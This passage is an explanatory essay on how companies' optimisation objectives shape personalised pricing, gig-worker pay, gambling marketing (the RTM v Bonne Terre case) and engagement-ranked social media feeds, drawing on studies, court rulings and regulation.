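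Evidence about surge pricing, which raises fares when passengers outnumber drivers, is weak evidence about prices set person by person. CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, cites a 2024 paper by Juan Camilo Castillo on surge pricing at Uber. According to CCIA's summary, surge pricing raised total welfare by 2.15 per cent of gross revenue compared with a flat tariff. Riders gained, while the platform's profits and drivers' earnings fell slightly. Surge fares can help riders by keeping scarce cars for those who most want one, but raising a passenger's fare because they never check rival apps doesn't have that effect.

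Location data makes it hard to separate dynamic pricing from personalised pricing. Uber has to know where a passenger is before it can quote a fare, but an address can also suggest the passenger's income, and a hospital entrance can suggest urgency. Legislators haven't agreed on the terms either. Maryland's new law uses "dynamic pricing" to mean personalised pricing.

### How a company learns what people will pay

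Old sales records are a poor guide to price elasticity. A shop that raises umbrella prices when it rains will find that it sold the most umbrellas at the highest price. To learn how customers respond to price, the shop has to vary it for reasons unrelated to demand, and the cleanest way to do that is an A/B test.

Suppose an item costs a shop $2, and the shop shows half its online customers a price of $4 and the other half $5. At $4, 40 per cent of customers buy, whether or not they live near a rival shop. At $5, 20 per cent of those near a rival buy, compared with 32 per cent of those with no rival nearby.

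| Profit per 100 customers | At $4 | At $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival shop nearby | $80 | $60 |
| No rival nearby | $80 | $96 |
| Average, if the groups are equal in size | $80 | $78 |

A shop that must charge everyone the same price chooses $4, but one that can use addresses charges $5 to customers with no rival shop nearby and $4 to the others, and earns $88 on average. In the same way, a machine-learning model uses many features at once to estimate each customer's chance of buying at each price, and the live optimiser picks the price that maximises that chance multiplied by the profit per sale.

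The random test in this example needs no personal data. The prices become personalised only when the shop links the results to its customers' addresses. A company can therefore run price tests for years and truthfully say that it assigned every price at random, while collecting the evidence it would need to personalise prices later.

### The Federal Trade Commission's look at the sellers of pricing tools

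In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered eight suppliers of pricing technology to answer questions. The orders covered the products on offer, the data those products used, the clients who used them and the effect on the prices people pay, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

In early findings published in January 2025, FTC staff said that grocers, clothing companies and others were using outside firms to set online prices for individual shoppers (Durbin, 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*). The data included shoppers' locations, their browsing histories and how long they left items in a virtual cart. The staff also gave a hypothetical example of a shopper whose profile suggests a new baby and who sees more expensive thermometers on the first page of results.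 In that example, the shop gets the parent to spend more by changing the order of the results, without changing any prices.

These findings show what the tools can do and that retailers bought them, but not how often anybody paid more. The FTC's two Republican commissioners objected to publishing the findings before staff had finished collecting facts, according to National Law Review's *FTC to Launch New Study on Personalized Pricing*. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, now chairs the agency. In August 2026 the FTC said it still did not know how widely businesses use individualised prices, TechSpot reported. The guide on Mondaq says the 2025 report "confirmed surveillance pricing is widespread", which goes further than the agency's own claims.

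### The Instacart tests

Instacart calls itself the largest online grocery marketplace in North America. In 2022 it bought Eversight, a company whose software runs price experiments for retailers and brands. Instacart advertised that the software could raise a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 per cent. It also told retailers that shoppers would not know they were in an experiment and that the price changes for any one shopper were "negligible".

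For *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative worked with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union to compare the prices Instacart showed different shoppers. They ran five sessions in September 2025, covering three Safeway and two Target stores in four cities. Volunteers joined a video call, opened the same store on Instacart at the same time, put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts and sent in screenshots without buying anything. One small group did this together in a conference room in Washington, D.C. Of the 437 people who submitted prices, 193 sent records complete enough to analyse.

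About 74 per cent of the items appeared at more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent. The same basket from one Seattle Safeway cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper. Across all the tests, basket totals varied by about 7 per cent.

Groundwork calculated its headline figure of about $1,200 a year by applying the 7 per cent to the $17,424 that Instacart estimates a household of four adults spends on groceries. That is the gap between a household consistently shown higher prices and one consistently shown lower prices, not the amount a typical family overpays. For example, 62 per cent of the Seattle shoppers saw Wheat Thins crackers at the top price of $4.89, and 8 per cent saw them at $3.99. The average price across all shoppers was about $4.73, so most saw a price only 3 per cent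 above the average, though 23 per cent above the lowest price. This also fits Instacart's statement that most customers see the standard price, if $4.89 was the standard.

The researchers found no sign that prices depended on personal data. They compared prices by age, race, gender, income and, for the Target stores, previous use of Instacart, and the differences were small and not statistically meaningful. Shoppers fell into groups whose members saw identical prices across the whole basket, which fits Instacart's account that it assigns customers to test groups at random. But with fewer than 40 usable records per session on average, the tests could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also could not check whether prices depended on browsing history or other data they had not collected. Groundwork and its partners showed that Instacart ran hidden price experiments at scale, but not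 that it personalised prices.

They also found a test that varied how good the bargain looked but not the price, which is harder to defend as an experiment on prices. Every shopper at a Washington Safeway saw Heinz ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price beside it was $5.29 for some people and as much as $5.59 for others.

Instacart answered that retailers set their own prices, that ten retail partners ran limited, short-term tests, and that the tests used no personal or demographic data. But Target did not set its prices on Instacart, and said it had no business relationship with the company. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge for its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

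On 22 December 2025 Instacart ended the programme, which Fortune (2025) described as a way for retailers to learn what prices customers would pay. In a statement, Instacart promised that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices, and it again denied using personal data or individual shopping behaviour. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores, and brands can still fund promotions. Instacart had told the researchers that consumer goods companies using its advertising product may use behavioural data to decide who gets a discount, so shoppers can still get personalised prices through coupons.

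Setting prices at random does not single out captive users, but the company can use the results to do so. Instacart's chief executive told investors in 2024 that its algorithms help identify the product categories in which customers are more sensitive to price. Under the pricing rule, a retailer with that knowledge puts the largest markups on products people keep buying when prices rise. A family with a baby then pays more than other customers, even though everyone sees the same price for nappies.

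### The case for personalised prices

Defenders of personalised prices have their best evidence in the ZipRecruiter experiment, in which most customers gained although customers as a group lost. Dubé and Misra add that customers as a whole may gain under some welfare measures that give weight to equality. Anyone who cares more about a dollar saved by a small firm than a dollar lost by a large one could reasonably prefer the personalised prices.

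Dubé and Misra count a customer as better off if the personalised price is below $327, the most profitable single price, so a firm that used to pay $99 and now pays $250 counts as better off. This is the right comparison for judging a ban on personalised pricing, because a company that has learned that $327 earns more will not go back to $99 when a legislature forbids personalisation. But most of the extra profit came from running the price experiment. A better single price alone earned 55 per cent more than the original price, and personalised prices earned 86 per cent more.

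CCIA relies on the study to argue that personalised pricing in practice looks like a shop giving discounts to customers who have shown they are sensitive to price. It says this can make a market fairer, because those customers are often poorer. The argument is plausible for goods that people can buy elsewhere or go without, but less so for groceries in a district with one supermarket. An experiment by one seller also cannot show what happens when its rivals personalise prices too, which could push prices down as they compete for each other's customers.

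### When the fare and the pay come apart

In its early years, Uber paid drivers the passenger's fare minus a fixed percentage. With a 25 per cent commission on a £20 fare, the driver received £15 and Uber £5. Uber could not earn more from a trip unless the driver also earned more.

That link disappears when the platform sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately. It might charge the passenger £22, offer the driver £13 and keep £9, which is 41 per cent of the fare. The passenger doesn't see the driver's pay when booking, and the driver has to decide within seconds whether to accept.

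The arithmetic of pay mirrors the pricing rule. Let v be what a trip brings in after the platform's other costs, w the driver's pay, and s the elasticity of supply, meaning the percentage fall in the trips that drivers are willing to make when pay falls by one per cent. A one per cent pay cut saves the platform 0.01 × w on each trip. It also loses 0.01 × s of the trips, each of which brought in v − w. At the most profitable level of pay the two are equal, which gives

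(v − w) / w = 1 / s

If a trip is worth £20, the best pay for the platform is £15 when the driver's elasticity is 3 and £10 when it is 1. A student who drives on Saturdays and can stop at any time has a high elasticity, while a driver who has leased a car for the job and owes a payment every Friday has a low one. Like a captive user, the leaseholder will accept a pay cut that would make the student stop driving.

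A platform can learn these elasticities the way a shop learns its customers'. Each offer a driver accepts or declines gives the platform some evidence of what that driver will work for. The main dispute is whether any platform uses this evidence to set pay for individual drivers.

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, argues in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) that platforms pay workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas that draw on detailed data about location, behaviour, supply and demand. Her argument is based on years of fieldwork with drivers in California. Drivers told her that the job felt like gambling because they could not predict what they would earn in an hour. She argues that more transparency would not solve this, since a driver who knew the formula would still have an unpredictable wage, and she wants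 legislators to ban the practice.

Her definition covers pay that varies only with supply and demand as well as pay based on a driver's own record. Evidence that pay varies a lot therefore supports her complaint about unstable wages, but it does not establish that Uber studies each driver's weak points. Uber has rejected her account and denies basing a driver's pay on personal characteristics or history.

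### What happened to Uber drivers' pay in Britain

Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford measured Uber drivers' pay without the company's cooperation. They relied on UK drivers' legal right to copies of the data that companies hold about them. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), they worked with drivers and trade union organisers to collect and analyse records of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, from before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023.

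After the change, the drivers' average hourly pay fell from more than £22 to just over £19, adjusted for inflation and before the cost of running a car. Uber's median share of the fare rose from about 25 per cent to 29 per cent, and on some trips it took more than half. Drivers also spent more time waiting for work, their pay became harder to predict, and the gap between better-paid and worse-paid drivers widened.

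The higher commission explains only part of the fall in hourly pay. A rise from 25 to 29 per cent would have cut a driver's income by about 5 per cent if fares and waiting times had stayed the same, but hourly pay fell by roughly 14 per cent. Longer waits between trips presumably account for some of the rest. Because Uber pays drivers by the trip, an idle driver costs it almost nothing and shortens the wait for the next passenger, so the company has little direct reason to keep drivers' waits short.

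The study covered 258 volunteers, a tiny part of Uber's British workforce. Its before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the new pricing from other changes, such as the number of drivers on the road. But the drivers' trip records are much better evidence than their memories, and a rising commission is difficult to attribute to a weak market, because Uber sets it. The study does not show that Uber uses individual profiles. A pricing system that treated every driver identically could also have produced wider gaps between them, for instance by favouring particular districts or hours.

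Uber said it did not recognise the figures and that it guarantees drivers at least the National Living Wage, the UK's legal minimum for adults. That guarantee has covered drivers since 2021, when the UK Supreme Court ruled that they were workers, not independent contractors. But Uber applies it only from the moment a driver accepts a trip, so it does not cover time spent waiting for one, which the study found had increased.

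US regulators have begun to ask about pay as well as prices. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to charge some customers more and pay some workers less, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026).

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union has gone further on pay and working conditions, at least on paper. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four missed the deadline. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. It adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have carried out parts of the directive,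 and that Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status.

Under the directive, a worker is presumed to be an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the platform then has to prove otherwise, and that how the work is actually done counts for more than the wording of the contract. For contracts already running on the deadline, the presumption applies only from that day.

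Other provisions require platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions about them. Workers have the right to human review of significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. Platforms must not process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. They also must not monitor private conversations, track workers off duty or predict who will join a union, as Human Rights Watch explains in *EU* (2026).

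Most of the EU's estimated 43 million platform workers are still waiting for these protections. In late November eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft law, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that the country would be late. The European Commission can take such governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a different directive. Some national laws may also be weaker than the existing rules. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, sees a serious risk that Czechia will use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protections in other sectors, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

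### Disclosure or prohibition

American legislators have concentrated on prices. New York's disclosure act took effect in November 2025 and requires a notice beside any price that an algorithm set using the shopper's personal data. Several states and cities have since passed bans on the practice, mostly in food shops. National Law Review describes the Maryland and Connecticut laws in detail.

| Law | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
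|---|---|---|
| New York State disclosure act | Requires the notice and restricts the use of data on protected groups, such as race or disability, to set prices | In force since 10 November 2025 |
| Maryland | Forbids large food retailers and food delivery services to use personal data to raise a specific consumer's price for tax-exempt food | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Bans personalised pricing by retailers and delivery services. Other online sellers must disclose increases | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
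| New Jersey | Bans personalised pricing, with groceries as the main target | Signed in July 2026 |
| Seattle | Bans personalised pricing | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Bans personalised pricing by most businesses, with exemptions for discounts | Passed on 12 November 2026. The mayor has said he will sign |
| New York State One Fair Price Act | Would replace the disclosure act with a broad ban | Passed in June 2026 but unsigned as of 24 November |

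Published accounts of the New Jersey law differ on its scope and penalties. The guide on Mondaq describes a ban that applies to groceries, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation and a right for consumers to sue. WHYY's *New Jersey Gov. Sherrill signs the Fair Price Protection Act* describes a law that covers goods and services sold to the public, with fines of $10,000 for a first offence and $20,000 after that.

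The New York City Council passed its ban on surveillance pricing by 44 votes to 5. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has 30 days to sign or veto the bill, and it becomes law if he does neither, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. The ban would take effect a year later. The Council's case for it includes an allegation that a large taxi app charged passengers more when their phone batteries were low. The allegation appears to go back to a 2016 interview with Keith Chen, then an economist at Uber, who said that people with low batteries accept surge fares more readily, but that Uber did not use this to set prices.

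Federal regulators have not yet issued a binding rule on personalised pricing. In April 2026 the FTC opened a consultation on fees for online food delivery, which also asks whether platforms tell customers about personalised prices. In August it proposed a policy statement under which hiding personalised pricing could count as deception, and it received more than 3,700 comments by the 25 September deadline. Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026) still described the statement as a draft on 2 December. The FTC concedes in the draft that it has no power to ban personalised pricing outright.

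The FTC argues for disclosure because people who do not know about personalised pricing cannot respond by finding another seller or restricting access to their data. This argument is convincing for shoppers who can buy elsewhere, but those who cannot would only learn from the notice why their bill is high.

New York's notice, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data," is also uninformative because it doesn't specify which data the company used or whether the shopper is paying more or less than other people. Uber now shows the notice to New Yorkers but calls the law poorly drafted and insists that it calculates fares only from location and demand, according to Liberal.gr's *Νέος νόμος στη Νέα Υόρκη για την γνωστοποίηση της εξατομικευμένης τιμολόγησης*, a Greek report that draws on The New York Times. If Uber is right, passengers can see the notice on fares that aren't personalised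 in the ordinary sense. Connecticut's notice is better because it must state that the seller used personal data to increase the price, which gives shoppers a reason to look elsewhere.

A ban helps people who would not have acted on a notice, but it can also take discounts away from people who would have received them, which is business groups' main objection. WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026) reported that Mike Durant, who represents New York's grocers, said his members would stop offering loyalty programmes under the state bill as written. The state attorney general's office replied that most programmes could continue.

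### Limits on data and limits on the objective

Legislators have tried to meet that objection by exempting discounts, and how much the bans achieve will depend on those exemptions. In the earlier example of two groups of buyers, the seller's best prices were 60 for captive users and 35 for mobile ones. The seller can get the same result without a surcharge by listing the product at 60 for everyone and sending mobile users a coupon for 25.

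Maryland and Connecticut both exempt certain customer-retention offers. These offers go to customers who might otherwise leave, so captive users are unlikely to get them. New York City's bill is stricter about data. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), a business may base a discount on a customer's purchases from that business, but may not combine them with browsing behaviour or information from data brokers. It must also tell customers on request which personal data it considered and how. Yet purchase history alone can show that one customer buys nappies at full price every Thursday while another returns only when there is a coupon. The state bill partly addresses this by requiring businesses to offer discounts uniformly to all eligible customers and forbidding discounts that encourage shoppers to complete a purchase after putting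 an item in the cart.

Most of these laws restrict the data a seller may use to pursue profit, but none changes that objective. Maryland's rule against charging a specific consumer a higher price comes closer to limiting the prices themselves, though the final text dropped wording that would have covered groups of consumers. A seller who sorts customers into a few hundred groups may therefore have more freedom to vary prices than one who sets a price for each customer.

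Rules on pay can change what the objective rewards. A ban on using drivers' emotional data leaves a platform free to widen the gap between fare and pay by other means, but a minimum wage for all the time a driver is available would restrict that freedom. If an hour of waiting costs the platform £12, keeping 50 spare drivers for an hour costs £600, so the most profitable number of idle drivers falls. The platform might respond by limiting how many people can log in, which would hurt those who rely on driving whenever they choose. But gig workers in the United States and a dozen other countries told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30 to 50 per cent of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. The EU directive could make platforms pay for some waiting time where national law treats drivers as employees and counts waiting as work.

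## Betting apps and addicted customers: the Sky Betting case

A betting app, like a grocery app, can treat each customer differently, though mostly through free bets and emails rather than prices. Its revenue is the money customers stake minus the money they win back, so a customer's value to the company is the amount they lose. Many people consider a modest loss a fair price for an evening's entertainment. But a model that identifies the most valuable customers selects those with the largest expected losses, and some of the people who lose the most cannot stop gambling.

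### Where the revenue comes from

David Forrest and Ian McHale of the University of Liverpool studied about 140,000 British online gambling accounts for *Patterns of Play* (2022) and found that about 86 per cent of betting revenue came from 5 per cent of accounts. Revenue figures can exaggerate concentration because they are net of customers' winnings. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 5 lose £2,000 each, 70 lose £50 each and 25 win £75 each. The company takes £13,500 from the losers, pays the winners £1,875 and keeps £11,625. The five biggest losers supply £10,000, which is 86 per cent of revenue but 74 per cent of all losses. On either measure, the company depends on these five customers, much as the average in the earlier feed example was raised by 20 heavy users.

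Heavy losses do not prove addiction, since a wealthy customer can lose £2,000 without noticing. But a House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that 60 per cent of the industry's profits came from the 5 per cent of gamblers who had a gambling problem or were at risk of one. On those figures, the industry makes about 28 times as much profit from the average person in that group as from the average gambler outside it. The estimate is rough, because researchers identify problem gamblers by questionnaire and "at risk" includes many people who are not addicted. Even so, it suggests that ranking customers by predicted revenue would put many problem gamblers near the top.

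### What Sky Betting recorded and predicted

The English case RTM v Bonne Terre shows how one such system worked. A recovering gambler, whom the courts call RTM, sued Bonne Terre and the other company behind Sky Betting and Gaming. He activated his account in April 2017. Bonne Terre sent him direct marketing from 28 July 2017 until it suspended his account for safer-gambling reasons in late 2018 or early 2019, according to the AI Incident Database (2026).

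Evidence in the case showed that Sky Betting held around 500 continuously updated behavioural data points on each customer, as Computer Weekly's *High Court* reported. RTM's data filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets, according to The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025).

The company used these records to work out facts such as a customer's favourite time of day to gamble. It also built propensity models, which estimate how likely a customer is to do something. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes one that predicted whether people who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them. Another predicted whether bingo players would try side games. Others flagged "abnormally high activity customers" so that the company could improve their offers. The marketing team used customers' responses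 to each campaign to plan the next, a process the High Court likened to a continuous feedback loop.

The company labelled RTM a "high-value" customer and, when he stopped gambling, a customer to "win back". The Guardian counted at least 1,389 marketing emails to him in 2017 and 2018, or more than two a day once they began. The newspaper reported that the emails offered free bets and prizes, that he often deposited money as a direct result, and that he lost £46,000.

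*What a gambling app knows about you*, a New York Times report syndicated in Jordan News, describes a man called Gregg who had stopped gambling. Sky Bet's software estimated that he would be worth about $1,500 if he started again. An email that raised the chance of that by one in a thousand would be worth $1.50 on average and cost almost nothing to send. A company that counts only revenue therefore has good reason to keep emailing people who have stopped gambling, unless the emails drive them to unsubscribe.

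### The same records used to predict harm

Repeated late-night deposits may help predict both next month's revenue and whether a customer will soon ask to be barred from the site. An engineer can train a model for each outcome using the same customer records. The company's objective then determines which prediction it acts on.

Sky Betting had rules that stopped marketing to customers at high risk. But the High Court found that the financial triggers were too high for a man of RTM's modest means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. A hypothetical trigger of £5,000 a month would flag a surgeon who could afford to lose that much but miss a warehouse worker who lost his entire monthly wage of £1,800. The company's witnesses accepted that some of the customers most attractive to the marketing team might also be those most at risk, Computer Weekly reported.

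Harm-detection models do considerably better than chance. *Using machine learning to retrospectively predict self-reported gambling problems in Quebec* (Murch et al., 2023) combined the betting records of about 9,000 users of a state-owned gambling site with their answers to a questionnaire on problem gambling. The best models gave a user with a gambling problem a higher risk score than a user without one a little over 80 per cent of the time.

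Most of the people such a model flags may not have a gambling problem, because problem gamblers are a minority. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 customers have a gambling problem, and that a model finds three quarters of them but wrongly flags a fifth of everyone else. It flags 225 problem gamblers and 1,940 other people, so only about one flag in ten is right. That is accurate enough for stopping promotional emails, which does little harm to the wrongly flagged customers, but a poor basis for closing accounts. A bookmaker also tolerates many errors in its marketing models, since most people who receive an offer ignore it.

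Many models that detect gambling harm are trained on self-exclusion, a customer's request to be barred, as a proxy for harm. This proxy misses people who have not yet admitted that they have a problem.

*Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling company, among the 0.5 per cent of customers who spent most. Customers received a phone call about their spending, a letter or no contact. Over the next twelve weeks, expected losses (stakes multiplied by the average share that each game keeps) fell by 29 per cent after a call, 15 per cent after a letter and 3 per cent with no contact. The trial selected people by spending alone, so a company can begin without an accurate harm model. But a company that depends on its biggest losers would lose much revenue if their losses fell by 29 per cent, and a state monopoly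 with a public-health mandate can accept that more easily than a listed bookmaker can.

### Why the High Court held his consent ineffective

RTM's legal case was mainly about consent. British law requires consent for most marketing emails and for advertising cookies, the small files that track browsing. The consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

RTM clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner in April 2017. According to Sky Betting's records, he opted in to marketing that July, and in April 2018 he ticked boxes accepting new terms and a new privacy notice, then chose to keep his marketing preferences. He remembered little of this and had not read the notices.

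Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled for RTM in January 2025. She considered what he had understood and wanted, whether he had made an autonomous choice, and what evidence the company had of his consent. In her view, a customer who freely decides to skip a privacy notice can still consent. But she found that RTM's clicks came directly from his craving to gamble, which made his consent "insufficiently freely given". The 2018 notices gave Sky Betting reasonably good evidence of consent from its customers in general, but she held that a company must be able to prove consent for the particular person who challenges it.

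According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025), the judge called the decision a fine balance and confined it to the facts and period of the case. Sky Betting said it fundamentally disagreed with the decision and had made significant changes to its controls over the previous six years.

### The appeal

The Court of Appeal allowed Sky Betting's appeal on all five grounds on 21 April 2026.

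| Question | High Court, 2025 | Court of Appeal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as consent | The customer's understanding and autonomy matter | Only the customer's outward signal and the circumstances around it matter |
| The opt-in of July 2017 | Too little evidence of what RTM did | He most likely ticked a box |
| Cookies | Sky Betting used them unlawfully for personalised direct marketing | No evidence that it used cookie data for the marketing he complained of |
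| Profiling for marketing | Unlawful | Not necessarily unlawful |

In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), Lord Justice Warby held that consent is something a person communicates, not a state of mind. He said a court should look at the customer's action, the information the company provided and the general relationship between the company and its customers, and that one customer's hidden vulnerability is irrelevant.

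His main practical argument was that companies could not comply with the High Court's test. Under that test, a bookmaker would break the law whenever someone with an undetectable addiction ticked a box, however good its forms were, and so would a shop whose customer was acting on a blackmailer's orders. He also noted that the judge had accepted that RTM wanted the marketing, perhaps even craved it. I find the argument about compliance persuasive as a reading of consent law, but under that reading consent does little to protect people whose problem is that they want more of the product.

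Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, had both proposed a compromise in which a customer's addiction would count if the company knew or should have known about it. Warby rejected this too, because courts would then have to investigate the state of mind of both sides. But he suggested that the same facts might make the company's use of the data unfair, which is a separate breach. A court deciding that question could consider whether the company had broken the Gambling Commission's code.

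On 28 September 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal in part. The court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists three issues, including whether consent has a subjective element, but does not specify which ones the permission covers.

### What remains undecided

No court has decided whether the marketing increased RTM's losses. The High Court left compensation for a later hearing, and 5 Essex Chambers' *Consent, gambling addiction, and the importance of the individual facts* (2025) warned after his victory there that he might not recover substantial losses. His claims that Sky Betting used his data unfairly are also unresolved, as is whether his clicks amounted to valid consent under the Court of Appeal's test.

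The High Court did not find that Sky Betting had grounds to know RTM was a problem gambler. The company conceded that a bookmaker with such grounds could not use its "legitimate interests", the usual alternative to consent, to justify marketing to that customer. A claim based on fairness would therefore probably depend on the harm model, and on whether a company that sets its triggers too high "should have known" what it would have learned with a better setting.

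It can be hard to prove that a gambling company knew a customer had a gambling problem. A Mr Gibson lost £1,480,728.84 over ten years on the Betfair betting exchange and sued to recover much of it. *High Court dismisses claim against Betfair*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the court held that gambling companies owe customers no general duty of care. His appeal failed because Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known that he was a problem gambler, according to CMS.

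### British rules on marketing and checks

Gambling companies also need a licence from the Gambling Commission, whose rules have become much stricter since RTM's account closed. Since 1 May 2025, customers have been able to choose which products a company may advertise to them and through which channels. For example, a customer can accept emails about football bets but refuse text messages about casino games. This helps people who want less marketing, though RTM's records showed that he had accepted it.

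The customer-interaction rules rely less on the customer's choice. Companies must monitor for signs of harm and act on them. Since February 2023 they have also had to stop marketing and new bonus offers when they detect strong indicators of harm. But each company defines those indicators in its own procedures, so a company that sets its thresholds too high can repeat the failure in RTM's case unless the Commission objects.

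Since 28 February 2025, a company must run a financial-vulnerability check when a customer's deposits exceed withdrawals by more than £150 in 30 days. The company cannot choose this threshold, which is low enough to reach people on modest incomes. But the check uses public records, such as bankruptcies and court judgments for debt, which show financial trouble only after it has reached a court or an insolvency register. A man who loses his whole wage every month but has never defaulted would pass.

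The Commission has also piloted fuller assessments for the heaviest spenders, using data from credit agencies. It reported in 2025 that almost all of these assessments could be done without asking customers for documents. That addresses a common complaint that the checks are intrusive, but it does not show that they reduce losses.

The industry replies that most customers gamble without harm and that intrusive checks push people towards unlicensed sites, which offer no protection. That risk is real, although companies that would lose revenue from the checks also benefit from citing it. The argument applies most strongly to demands for bank statements and hardly at all to a rule against sending free bets to someone the company has already flagged.

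Britain also limits how fast customers can lose money, regardless of what a company knows about them. Since April 2025, the maximum stake on an online slot game has been £5 a spin, and since May 2025 it has been £2 for people aged 18 to 24. A separate rule requires at least 2.5 seconds between spins. On a game that keeps 4 per cent of stakes, someone playing without a break at £5 a spin would still lose £288 an hour on average.

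## Feeds ranked for engagement: Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

Most people use Facebook, Instagram and YouTube for free. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, earn money by showing users advertisements. People who stay longer see more advertisements, so the companies earn more when users spend more time scrolling.

### How a feed scores a post

When someone opens the app, the recommender system gathers posts that it could show, some from friends and some from strangers. For each post, machine-learning models use the person's past behaviour to predict the chance of each action, such as a like, a comment or a share. The software multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

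score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The posts with the highest scores come first, apart from some adjustments such as pushing down suspected spam. The models learn the chances from data, but people at the company choose the weights. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained this in his testimony in New Mexico's case against Meta. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he said that Meta could also optimise for education or well-being, or ask users more often what they value.

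Suppose a feed ranks two posts, a friend's photo of her new baby and a complaint about plans to close a local school. The user has a 30 per cent chance of liking the photo and a 1 per cent chance of commenting on it. For the complaint, the chances are 8 per cent and 5 per cent. A like has a weight of 1.

| Weight on a comment | Score of the baby photo | Score of the complaint | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
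| 2 | 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 | 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 | Baby photo |
| 30 | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.08 + 1.50 = 1.58 | Complaint |

The order reverses once the weight on a comment exceeds 5.5, even though the posts and the user's habits stay the same. An insulting comment on the complaint also adds as much to the score as a kind comment on the photo, unless engineers build a way to distinguish them.

### YouTube's move from clicks to minutes

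Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations mainly rewarded views. A view counted even if the viewer left after a few seconds, so misleading titles and thumbnails helped videos get recommended. That year the company switched to rewarding watch time.

If 10 of every 100 people who see a video's title click on it and watch for one minute, while 4 of every 100 click on a second video and watch for ten, the first video gets more clicks but the second gets 40 minutes of watch time to the first's 10. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote in a 2021 company blog post that views fell by 20 per cent immediately after YouTube switched from ranking by clicks to ranking by watch time. Managers set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, and YouTube reached it that autumn.

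Watch time is a better proxy for satisfaction than clicks, but someone can watch for an hour and regret it. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and Goodrow wrote that it counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued" watch time. Few people answer the surveys, so a model predicts the ratings other viewers would have given. The surveys bring stated preferences into the ranking, but YouTube has not published how much weight they get relative to watch time. Viewers also rate each video separately, so the ratings could miss regret about a whole session, as when someone gives five stars to each of twelve videos but wishes they had stopped after the third.

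### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. According to internal documents, the company also made the change because comments and shares had fallen during 2017 and staff feared that people would eventually stop visiting.

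Those documents became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave them to The Wall Street Journal for a series called the Facebook Files. They showed that the new formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and thirty for a substantial comment. These points were then multiplied according to how close the two people were.

A comment is a weak proxy for a meaningful interaction, because people also comment when they are angry. Facebook's researchers reported that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage to reach readers, which is an example of adversarial Goodhart. One Polish party's staff told them that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative, but this is the party's own estimate, and it had an interest in blaming Facebook for its tone.

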